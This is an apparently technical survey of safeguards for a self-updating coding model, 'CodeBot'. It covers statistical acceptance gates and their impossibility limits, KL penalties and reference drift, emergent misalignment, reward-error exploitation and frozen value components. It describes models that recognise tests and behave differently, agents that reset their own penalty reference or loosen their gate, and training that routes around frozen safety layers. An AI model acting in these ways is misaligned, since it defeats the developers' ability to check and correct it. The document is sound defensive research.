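The Statistical Gödel Machine assumes bounded, independent paired differences and a stable test environment. Its designers say they tested it only at small and medium scale, without language-model agents, and with deliberately simple proposers. They also acknowledge that confirmation takes a lot of compute. One image experiment needed 30 training runs.

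A continually learning system can easily break the independence assumption. If CodeBot's developer uses the same test items for every update, each decision to accept or reject reveals something about those items, and later candidates may come to fit them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) handles this by treating every possible history of decisions as a separate comparison. The hundredth update follows 99 decisions, so there are 2⁹⁹ possible histories. Dividing the hundredth update's share equally among them would raise the number of items needed from 63,500 to about 407,000. A better division could reduce this number, but using new items would often be simpler. The correction also requires that the original items played no part in developing the system.

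Updates can also change the work a system faces. If CodeBot becomes better at security code, more security professionals may use it, and last month's test will no longer represent its users. Sengupta's system, which builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, subtracts a penalty for this shift from the measured gain. The penalty depends on how strongly an update changes the data, which the developer has to estimate. Sengupta says it is an open question whether the safety guarantee still holds when the system generates its own proposals and influences its own data. He also left this gate out of his live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

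### Why no automatic gate is exact

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic procedure can, for all programs, accept every true improvement and reject every other change, so better statistics wouldn't produce a gate that does.

Let the true score of a program be 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 if it outputs something else or runs forever. Suppose the current program *p* scores 0. A gate *V* takes *p* and a candidate *q* as input, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects *q*. Let *q* be a program that runs *V* on *p* and *q*, then outputs 0 if *V* accepts and 1 if *V* rejects. Such a program exists because a program can contain its own description.

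If *V* accepts *q*, *q* scores 0, so the gate accepts a change that isn't an improvement. If *V* rejects *q*, *q* scores 1, so the gate rejects a real improvement. The same argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that not all programs score the same.

Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. If a gate that uses coin tosses gave the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every pair of programs, an ordinary program could check every possible sequence of tosses and return the more likely answer, making it an exact gate, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate makes *q* harder to construct, but *q* still exists, and a proposer can learn about a hidden gate from its decisions. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult people.

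A gate can avoid accepting bad updates if it is allowed to reject good ones, and vice versa. Rejecting everything prevents bad updates, and so does requiring a proof of improvement in a reliable proof system. But a proof-based gate must reject infinitely many real improvements. To prove that *q* is better than *p*, it has to prove that *p* scores 0, and *p* may score 0 because it runs forever. No reliable proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

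These are worst-case results. The theorem shows that some candidate defeats each gate, but not that such candidates are common, and CodeBot's training is unlikely to produce *q*. A rough practical counterpart to *q* would be a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

### Passing every test while getting worse

Moser and colleagues get an exact gate by limiting what it measures. Their bounded score is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within *T* steps. The gate runs each of a limited number of candidates for at most *T* steps and returns one that scores higher than the current program, if any does. The trick with *q* no longer works, because *q* would have to run the whole gate first. That takes more than *T* steps, so *q* scores 0.

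The guarantee covers the bounded score, which can move in the opposite direction from the true one. In their example, the true score counts every task that a program eventually gets right, and the bounded score counts only those it gets right in time. With 20 tasks, ten updates can change the results like this:

| Updates accepted | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
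|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each update replaces two slow correct answers with one fast correct answer and one wrong answer. The gate applies the bounded score correctly when it accepts the update, and no deception is involved. An error budget wouldn't help, since it limits mistakes about the bounded score and there are none here.

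Something similar could happen to CodeBot if its test stopped after ten minutes. Updates might replace slow, careful security checks with quick ones that find only the obvious faults. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed limit for routine updates and sometimes re-evaluating with a larger one. In the example, a long enough test would reveal the loss after the first update. They do not say how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

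### Updates that outgrow the evidence

A series of updates can also undermine learning, even if each one seems justified. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes, using the sign of a polynomial. The learner can increase the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit to its data. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labelling of ten points, so a perfect fit to ten points gives no assurance that the learner will classify an eleventh correctly.

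A family's VC dimension is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* in this example, it is *d* + 1. Here, a family is learnable if a fixed number of examples is enough to get close to its best rule with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from. Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves this property if and only if the set of all rules the learner could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version isn't enough, because a long series of simple versions can together include rules for every possible labelling.

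The proposed gate accepts a new version only if it stays within a family of rules that the developer fixed in advance, with a cap on its VC dimension, and if the error rate on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε limits the measurement error for every rule in the family, and τ is the required improvement. With high probability, each accepted update then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. If CodeBot started 10 percentage points above the lowest possible error rate and τ were 1 point, the gate could accept at most ten updates. The developer could safely reuse the validation data for all of them, since ε covers the whole family at once.

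A network with a fixed architecture already has a finite VC dimension, but for a large language model the resulting bound would be too loose to be useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often generalise far better than such worst-case theory predicts. Their result is more relevant to a CodeBot that can keep adding tools, code and notes without limit, but the result requires independent data from a fixed distribution, which users don't provide.

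The guarantee fails if CodeBot can loosen its own gate. Wang and colleagues say that the gate must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the cap, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gate itself. For CodeBot, the proved write permissions discussed earlier could keep the gate fixed.

### A gate for CodeBot's specification

Most of these gates look for an improvement in an average score, which can hide a loss in one behaviour. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their prompts, code and tools in response to failures, which may damage work they already did well. If the agent fails on a share *Z* of its work, and its scores on the rest change by at most δ on average, the overall score is certain to rise only if the failed work adds more than (1 − *Z*)δ to it. With *Z*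 = 0.2 and δ = 0.03, that is 0.024. CodeBot could meet this condition while complying with more requests for malware, as long as its coding improved enough.

The gate therefore has to test each behaviour in the specification separately. For harmful requests, the limit is a rise of 2 percentage points. If the gate checked only that the measured rise was below 2 points, an update with a true rise of exactly 2 points would pass about half the time. A stricter gate would accept an update only if the upper confidence bound on the rise was below 2 points.

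Suppose the release version complies with 2% of harmful requests. With 1,000 requests and the error shares given above, a normal approximation implies that the measured rise must be below about 0.6 points to pass at the first update. By the hundredth update, the margin for error is about 3.4 points, so even a measured rise of zero would fail. With about 5,000 requests, an unchanged CodeBot would pass 95% of the time. The test for stopping when told to would also need a small positive tolerance, since no number of trials can show that a failure rate is exactly zero.

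The developer needn't divide each update's error share among the three behaviours. An update that exceeds any one tolerance can be accepted only if the test for that behaviour wrongly passes it, and the update's share already limits the probability of that error. As in the specification, every comparison should be with the release version.

This gate keeps two strengths of the formal work. The developer has to state its assumptions before testing, and the 5% limit covers the whole series of updates. But the limit applies only to CodeBot's scores on requests drawn the same way as the test requests. It doesn't cover a new kind of malware request or a change in CodeBot's reasons for refusing that leaves its test answers the same.

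## Penalising divergence from a reference policy

A gate checks an update after training, but developers can also change the training itself so that the model stays near a version they have already tested. They save that version as a reference policy and subtract a penalty from the reward when the new model's output probabilities move away from the reference policy's. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) describes this as the standard way of training language models on human preferences.

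### The objective and its optimum

The penalty uses KL divergence. For a given request, let π(*y*) be the probability that the new policy gives response *y*, and let π_ref(*y*) be the same probability for the reference. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The divergence is zero when the policies agree, and it becomes large when the new policy favours responses that the reference almost never gives. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. It isn't symmetric, so swapping the two policies usually gives a different number.

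Training then maximises

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where *r* is the reward, the expectation is over the new policy's responses, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the policy that maximises this exactly:

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

*Z* is the sum of π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the result, rearrange it as *r*(*y*) = β ln[π*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] + β ln *Z* and substitute this into *J*. The reference cancels out, leaving

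*J*(π) = β ln *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the unique optimum.

Suppose CodeBot's release version complies with one kind of malware request 0.1% of the time. Based on users' reactions, complying earns 5 more reward than refusing, and β is 1. The formula multiplies the weight of complying by e⁵, or about 148, so it rises from 0.001 to 0.148 while the weight of refusing stays at 0.999. CodeBot will therefore comply 0.148/(0.148 + 0.999) = 12.9% of the time.

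Without a penalty, the optimal policy would comply every time, so the penalty prevents most of the damage. But complying has still become 129 times as common, with a divergence of only about 0.5 nats. If one request in a hundred were like this and nothing else changed, the average divergence would be about 0.005 nats.

The formula also gives the minimum penalty strength that would meet CodeBot's specification, which allows compliance with harmful requests to rise from 2% to 4%. That increase roughly doubles the odds of compliance, so β must be at least 1.4 times the reward advantage of complying, or about 7 in this case.

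### Fixed and moving references

A continually learning system trains many times, so its developer has to decide whether to update the reference too. Classical PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, compares each new version with the one before it, as Cha and Cho point out, whereas preference training almost always keeps the initial fine-tuned model as the reference.

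The choice makes a large difference. In the example, suppose training reaches the optimum in every round and the reward never changes:

| Training round | Compliance with a fixed reference | Compliance when the reference is reset before each round |
|---|---|---|
| Release version | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 99.97% |

If the reference stays fixed at the release version, the optimum depends only on that version and the reward, so further rounds of training don't change it. Resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round lets the changes accumulate, and each round multiplies the odds of complying by 148 again. After *k* rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*k r*(*y*)/β), where π_ref is the release version. A single round with β divided by *k* would produce the same policy.

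Small steps can lead to the same result. If complying earned only 0.1 more reward, one update would raise CodeBot's compliance rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, a change no practical test would detect. After 100 updates with a moving reference, or about three weeks, CodeBot would comply 95.7% of the time. With a fixed reference, the rate would still be 0.11%.

Adding up the divergences between successive versions doesn't reveal the problem either. In the table's example, the divergences in the first two rounds are 0.5 and 1.8 nats, a total of 2.3, but the resulting policy is 6.4 nats from the release version. A safety report that mentions a KL penalty should therefore specify the reference policy and when it was last reset.

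### What a fixed reference costs in learning

The penalty depends on how unlikely a response was under the reference policy, not on whether it is harmful. If CodeBot's developer set β to 7 to protect refusals, the odds of a useful coding technique with the same reward advantage could also only double.

The penalty makes new knowledge even harder to learn. Suppose the release version would produce the correct call to the library released in March once in a billion attempts. With β at 1 and a reward advantage of 5, the optimal policy would produce it about once in 7 million. To raise this to 90%, the developer would have to reduce β to about 0.22, and then CodeBot would also comply with the malware requests almost every time.

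Cha and Cho call this problem the low-recall trap. A model that stays near its reference rarely produces the missing response, so training can seldom reward it, and when the model does produce it, the penalty may outweigh the reward. Cha and Cho studied references that had lost rare behaviours through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In experiments with artificial data and with the SmolLM2 language models, training on preferences after distillation gave lower rewards than training on them before distillation.

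A fixed reference can also undo earlier learning. With the reference fixed, the optimum depends only on the current reward, so if April's training tasks don't use the March library, nothing offsets the pull back towards a version without knowledge of the library. To prevent this, the developer would have to either keep some March tasks in every round or supply the library's documentation as text to both CodeBot and the reference. With the documentation, the reference would give the correct call a much higher probability, so CodeBot could learn to use it with little penalty.

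The most reasonable compromise is to reset the reference rarely and deliberately. If the developer decides in June to serve verified security teams, it can train that change, compare the new model with the original release across the whole specification, and adopt the new model as the reference. Each reset permits another round of drift, so people should make and record the decision rather than have the training program reset the reference automatically.

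### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Experiments on supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, show both the benefit and the drawback of the penalty. It works in a similar way there, but values of β aren't comparable with those above because the objective is to imitate the examples.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, which found that training on examples changed behaviour much more than reinforcement learning did, also tested four strengths of penalty. The researchers trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then compared 112 measurements of behaviour with the original models:

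| β | Average change, in percentage points | Measurements classed as shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

A weak penalty had little effect, while the strongest halved the average change. As expected from the formula, the strongest penalty also reduced beneficial changes, which matters because unpenalised fine-tuning caused beneficial changes about as often as harmful ones. Each combination of model, method and task had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

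In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on emergent misalignment, a more dangerous kind of drift. This happens when a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four such datasets and had another model judge its answers to general questions.

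| Training data | Misaligned general answers, no penalty | With penalty | Harmful answers on the trained subject, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed about 90% of the general misalignment, although it was calculated only on the training examples. It was much less effective against the behaviour the examples directly taught. A CodeBot trained on insecure code could stay polite and truthful about everything else while a quarter of its programs contained hidden flaws.

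To measure how much the penalty impairs learning, Kaczér and colleagues created a task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three swapped versions from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at about zero. But the penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

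The difference may be that the original model gave almost no probability to the correct answers about the symbols, but gave some to the correct answers in Faroese. If so, CodeBot could learn an unfamiliar library fairly easily under a penalty, but would struggle to learn a new version of a familiar library in which an existing function has changed what it does.

Kaczér and colleagues preferred a different method, which mixes in 5% of ordinary, harmless examples to which misaligned models assign especially low probability. It reduced general misalignment slightly more than the penalty, and the model could still learn the swapped symbols. However, it left the harmful behaviour on the trained subject intact and produced more incoherent answers than the penalty. They also cite other researchers' work showing that a little further training without the penalty can bring back general misalignment.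 A developer who uses a penalty would therefore have to apply it in every round of training.

### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

Reinforcement learning seems to preserve old abilities even when developers leave the penalty out. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, mathematics problems and two safety tests. Training Llama 3.1 8B on example solutions to the puzzle raised its puzzle accuracy by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its accuracy elsewhere by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised its puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points and slightly raised its accuracy elsewhere.

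That reinforcement learning used a penalty with β at 0.05. Removing it made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on following instructions. The small effect is unsurprising, because a penalty this weak hardly restricts where training can end up. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so under the formula the optimum could multiply the odds of a rewarded answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

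Chen and colleagues concluded that the models forgot less because they trained on their own current outputs (on-policy data). This only makes some of a model's own answers more likely and others less likely, whereas training on other examples pulls it towards text it might never have written. Fine-tuning had a similar benefit when the model generated new examples at the start of each pass through the data, but not when all the examples came from the initial model.

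In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data and tried to explain it with KL divergence. In a small experiment, a network learned to classify pictures of digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. The network could therefore solve the task in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others. The researchers measured how much of an earlier task, recognising pictures of clothes, the network forgot.

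Forgetting rose with the network's divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task. This divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. Training the network on the set of correct labels closest to its original behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In language models, the divergence accounted for only 71% of the variation.

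Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence on the new task and forgetting in their own models, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When they trained a small Qwen model on general knowledge, examples from a larger model made it diverge by 9.2 nats and lowered its scores on other tasks by 11.9 points. Examples from the model itself made it diverge by only 3.0 nats but lowered those scores by 14.0 points. Divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning of forgetting, but a low value does not prove that the model has kept its old behaviour.

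Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting with rewards of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the policy closest to the starting one among all those that always earn the reward. This is encouraging for behaviours that the reward doesn't affect, but it offers no protection when the reward favours the wrong action. For example, if CodeBot earns its reward only by complying, the closest policy that always earns it will always comply.

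### Whether reasoning models still train with it

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty at the time. This may no longer be true. Reasoning models learn largely from problems with automatically checkable answers, where the reward is more reliable and the case for a penalty is weaker. In recent research on this kind of training, Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* set the penalty coefficient β to 0.005, and Chen and colleagues tried both 0.05 and zero. These experiments used small models and don't establish what the leading companies do. But a developer can't assume that a reasoning model was trained with a KL penalty, or that a reported penalty was strong enough to matter.

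One reason to leave out the penalty is that it can reduce performance. Kaczér and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β at 0.1. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that for any limit on how far a model's written reasoning may drift from ordinary human language, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The theorem doesn't establish the size of this gain, which may be negligible on many tasks. They measured divergence from human language rather than from a saved model, but keeping a model close to a reference policy involves a similar trade-off.

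### When the reward has extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty can completely fail to limit the damage from a faulty reward if the reward's errors are extreme enough. In the paper, the measured reward is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of a response and *X* is the error. The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential function.

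Suppose that, because of rare scoring errors, the reference policy earns a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*². Its reward will then exceed 1,000 once in a million responses. If training raises this to 1% of responses, the average reward rises by at least 10, and the divergence from the reference is 0.08 nats. If training instead makes rewards above 100,000 occur once in 10,000 responses, the average again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.001 nats. Targeting even higher rewards can raise the average measured reward by any amount with almost no divergence. Because the resulting policy hardly differs from the reference, its true value may be no better.

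With a light tail, the same shift requires a larger divergence. If the chance of a reward above *t* were e^(−*t*), making rewards above 1,000 occur in 1% of responses would require a divergence of about 9.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that when *V* and *X* are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and *V* has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit.

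They then examined two open reward models, which are networks that score responses, and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but found none that would raise the reward much without a large divergence from the reference policy. Using the best string in 1% of responses would have required more than 13 nats of divergence for very little reward. They acknowledge that only some high-scoring policies are disastrous, so training may not find the disastrous ones, and that a reward with an upper limit rules them out.

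CodeBot's developer can therefore avoid this failure by scoring users' reactions on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1. But the malware example involves only moderate errors in the reward, always in the same direction, because users who want malware are pleased to get it. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem doesn't cover these errors, since it assumes that the error is unrelated to the true value.

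### When the reference is only an imitation

Cohen and colleagues raised a different objection, which applies even if the penalty works as intended. Developers trust the conduct of certain people, but the reference policy is usually a model that has learned to predict that conduct. Suppose these people never delete a customer's database, but the model is uncertain and gives deletion a probability of 0.1%. A new policy that copies the model, deleting databases 0.1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people's conduct.

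Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the trusted conduct and, like Hutter's AIXI, gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people well. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward.
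2. If the addition takes Δ bits of code, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. The event has never happened, so both programs have predicted all the data equally well, and no amount of past data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. A new policy can wait for the event and then pursue reward. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, however long it runs afterwards.

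If Δ were 100 bits, the divergence would total about 69 nats over the system's whole lifetime, or less than 0.0001 nats per token over a million tokens. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly.

No real model is such an imitator, so they also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student, and a policy trained from Mixtral by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher received reward when a program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the design of the network strictly limited the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral.

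With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, which guaranteed a score of 0.5 out of 1. The first few silent turns used up much of the 20 nats, but further silence added almost no divergence because Mixtral itself gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less consistently. Another language model judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version.

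A divergence of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 per token, but it is enough to make a policy certain to do something that the reference would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, since the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its high reward. It does show that a policy can switch to a simple, strange pattern with little divergence and then stay there.

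CodeBot's reference would be a version that evaluators have tested, which is better than an untested imitation. But tests can miss very rare behaviours. If the release version passed 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%. With β at 1, if the failing behaviour earned 5 more reward than the alternative, the optimal policy would fail 31% of the time.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If three plausible models put the chance of deleting the database at 2%, 0.5% and zero, the reference uses zero, and no policy with finite divergence from it will ever delete the database. The reference's probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues summarise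 the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". With high probability, the resulting penalty is at least as strict as one based on the trusted people themselves. No one yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model.

This remedy also conflicts with Cha and Cho's advice to use a reference that gives some probability to every behaviour the developer might later want. A broad reference makes rare behaviours easier to learn, whether good or bad. For CodeBot, a cautious reference seems right for actions such as deleting data, and a broad one for ordinary programming, but a single saved model can't easily be both.

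### Distance and motive

The tiling theorems are about whether an agent would choose to change itself. A KL penalty doesn't depend on the agent's preferences, so it can apply to updates from user ratings, which those theorems don't cover.

The penalty also doesn't measure motive. Like the specification's tests, it can't distinguish a CodeBot that refuses malware requests because they are harmful from one that refuses because it suspects a test, unless the training includes requests on which the two motives lead to different answers.

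Penalised training also gives a system no reason to keep the penalty. In the malware example, complying adds an average of 0.65 to the reward with the original reference and 4.78 after the reference is reset once. An agent that cared only about reward would therefore reset the reference whenever it could. A realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would keep the penalty if it were part of its utility function, but subtracting a penalty during training doesn't make it part of that function. The reference weights and β therefore need the same write protection as CodeBot's tests.

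The penalty can miss changes in behaviour that come from CodeBot's text memory. Suppose one of its notes says that users who object are always telling the truth. If the training program gives the same notes to CodeBot and the reference, both may comply more often, and the divergence between them can stay at zero. Giving the reference only its original notes would reveal the change, but training would then push CodeBot's weights to counteract all its new notes, including the useful ones. It is simpler to use the penalty for weight updates and catch changes from memory with the specification's tests, which run CodeBot with its current notes.

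## Freezing the parts that carry values

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, whether CodeBot is learning a new library or starting to comply with requests it used to refuse. A developer could instead let most of the system learn freely and hold only its values fixed. This could mean keeping the values in a separate component that never trains, freezing the layers or neurons that seem to produce them, or restricting each update to directions that leave chosen behaviour unchanged. An ordinary network has no boundary between its values and its skills, so the developer has to build one or find something close to it.

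### A frozen value module

A frozen value module scores outcomes or actions and doesn't train while the rest of the system does. CodeBot's developer could set one up as follows:

1. Before release, people label many requests and responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and the developer trains a scoring network on the labels.
2. The developer stops training the scorer and stores it where neither CodeBot nor its training program can change it.
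3. In each later round, CodeBot drafts several responses to a request and the scorer rates them.
4. The training program makes the higher-rated drafts more likely. In live use, CodeBot's software can also block any draft that scores below a threshold.

A frozen scorer is the closest neural counterpart to the explicit utility function in the formal research. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent judges every possible future by its current utility function, much as the developer would judge September's CodeBot by January's scorer.

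A trained scorer resembles the utility function in the theorems less than it seems to. That utility function applies directly to the agent's history, and it can't be inaccurate because it defines what the agent wants. A trained scorer only approximates what people want, and it may depend on another part of the system to describe what happened.

An approximate scorer has errors that the learner can find. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives top marks to one harmful draft in every 10,000 drafts. The risk is negligible if CodeBot writes a single draft, but if the training program picks the best of 10,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a harmful draft with top marks. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of search over many rounds, and if the scorer is frozen, its errors remain after the learner finds them. A low error rate on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence that the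 scorer will be accurate on the responses that training will favour.

### When the scorer's input changes

A developer can save computation by having the scorer read CodeBot's internal activity instead of its text. The encoder, the part of the network that turns text into lists of numbers, produces a vector *h*. A linear scorer then computes

*w* · *h* = |*w*| |*h*| cos θ,

where *w* is a fixed vector and θ is the angle between the two. Suppose that *h* for a malware request initially points the same way as *w*, and the scorer gives it a danger rating of 10. If later training turns *h* by 60 degrees without changing its length, the rating falls to 5. At 90 degrees it is zero, and at 120 degrees it is −5, so the scorer rates malware as especially safe. An engineer who checked that *w* still matched January's copy would find nothing wrong.

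Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, make the same point about any layer of a network. If a layer computes *f*(*Wh*), where *W* is its weight matrix and *f* a fixed function, small changes alter its output by approximately

*f*′(*Wh*) ⊙ (*W*Δ*h* + Δ*W* *h*),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Freezing the layer makes Δ*W* zero, but *W*Δ*h* remains.

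The nearest test of this on language models gave a mixed result. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained a linear scorer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's internal activity. They froze the scorer and applied it to the same model after training on harmful examples had removed the model's refusals. Across six models, the scorer still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time. However, its threshold for calling a request harmful often failed, classifying no more than 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 comparisons. The ranking mostly survived but the scores shifted across the threshold, so the reversal in the example above is an extreme case.

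Even a reliable scorer of this kind may not be measuring values. Lee and colleagues found that models with no safety training separated the two kinds of request almost as well as their safety-trained versions. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), a similar scorer recognised harmful requests with 98% accuracy after fine-tuning, but accuracy collapsed for a scorer that predicted the model's decision to refuse. CodeBot could therefore start complying with malware requests while still recognising them perfectly.

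### Frozen layers and neurons

To freeze part of the learner itself, researchers look for layers or neurons that behave differently on harmful and harmless requests. In later training, they set the gradients of the weights in those layers or neurons to zero, while the other weights update as usual.

Early results were mixed. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) recounts that one group identified middle layers important for safety and proposed freezing them. Another group showed in 2024 that freezing safety-critical neurons did not generally prevent later fine-tuning from removing a model's safety.

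Lee and colleagues have since shown that training can remove a model's refusals even when its earlier layers are frozen. They replaced a damaged model's internal state with the original model's, one layer at a time, to find the shallowest layer at which this restored refusals. They then froze the original model up to that depth, at least half of each network, and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. All six models refused at least 91% of harmful requests before training and at most 3% afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer at which refusals could be restored moved from 15 to 27 or 28, well above the frozen part, as the unfrozen layers learned to bypass the frozen ones.

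Freezing the layers did help a little, since a separate safety classifier judged fewer of the answers unsafe. It helped much more when harmful examples were rare. In Llama, freezing preserved refusals after ten harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of a mixed training set was harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8% to 14%. CodeBot's developer could therefore use freezing against occasional contamination. However, each result came from a single training run, so they don't show whether the effects of small amounts of harmful data add up over a hundred updates.

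Training on harmless data can also damage refusals, and much of this damage seems to occur near the output. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions and answers. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Their measurements suggest that the model still detected harmful requests but that its final layers no longer produced refusals in response. Freezing only the middle layers would still let those final layers change.

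*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method meant to spread safety across more of the network instead of guarding a few neurons. The method freezes the safety neurons it identifies and gradually removes the most important ones, so that training must build replacements elsewhere. This made attacks that delete a few key neurons ineffective. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to freeze values, because the values are then not contained in any one small part of the network.

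### Elastic weight consolidation

A developer can also make each weight harder to move in proportion to its importance. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which ties each weight to its old value as if by a spring. After the model learns task A, the procedure saves its weights θ*. It estimates the importance *F*ᵢ of each weight by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to A's answers. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. Training on task B then minimises

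*L*_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where *L*_B is the error on task B and λ sets the stiffness of all the springs.

Suppose that two weights start at 0, that λ is 1, and that each weight contributes ½(θᵢ − 1)² to the new task's error, so the new task alone would move both to 1. With the penalty, each weight settles at 1/(1 + *F*ᵢ), where *F*ᵢ is its importance. A weight with an importance of 99 moves only to 0.01, while one with an importance of 0.01 moves to 0.99.

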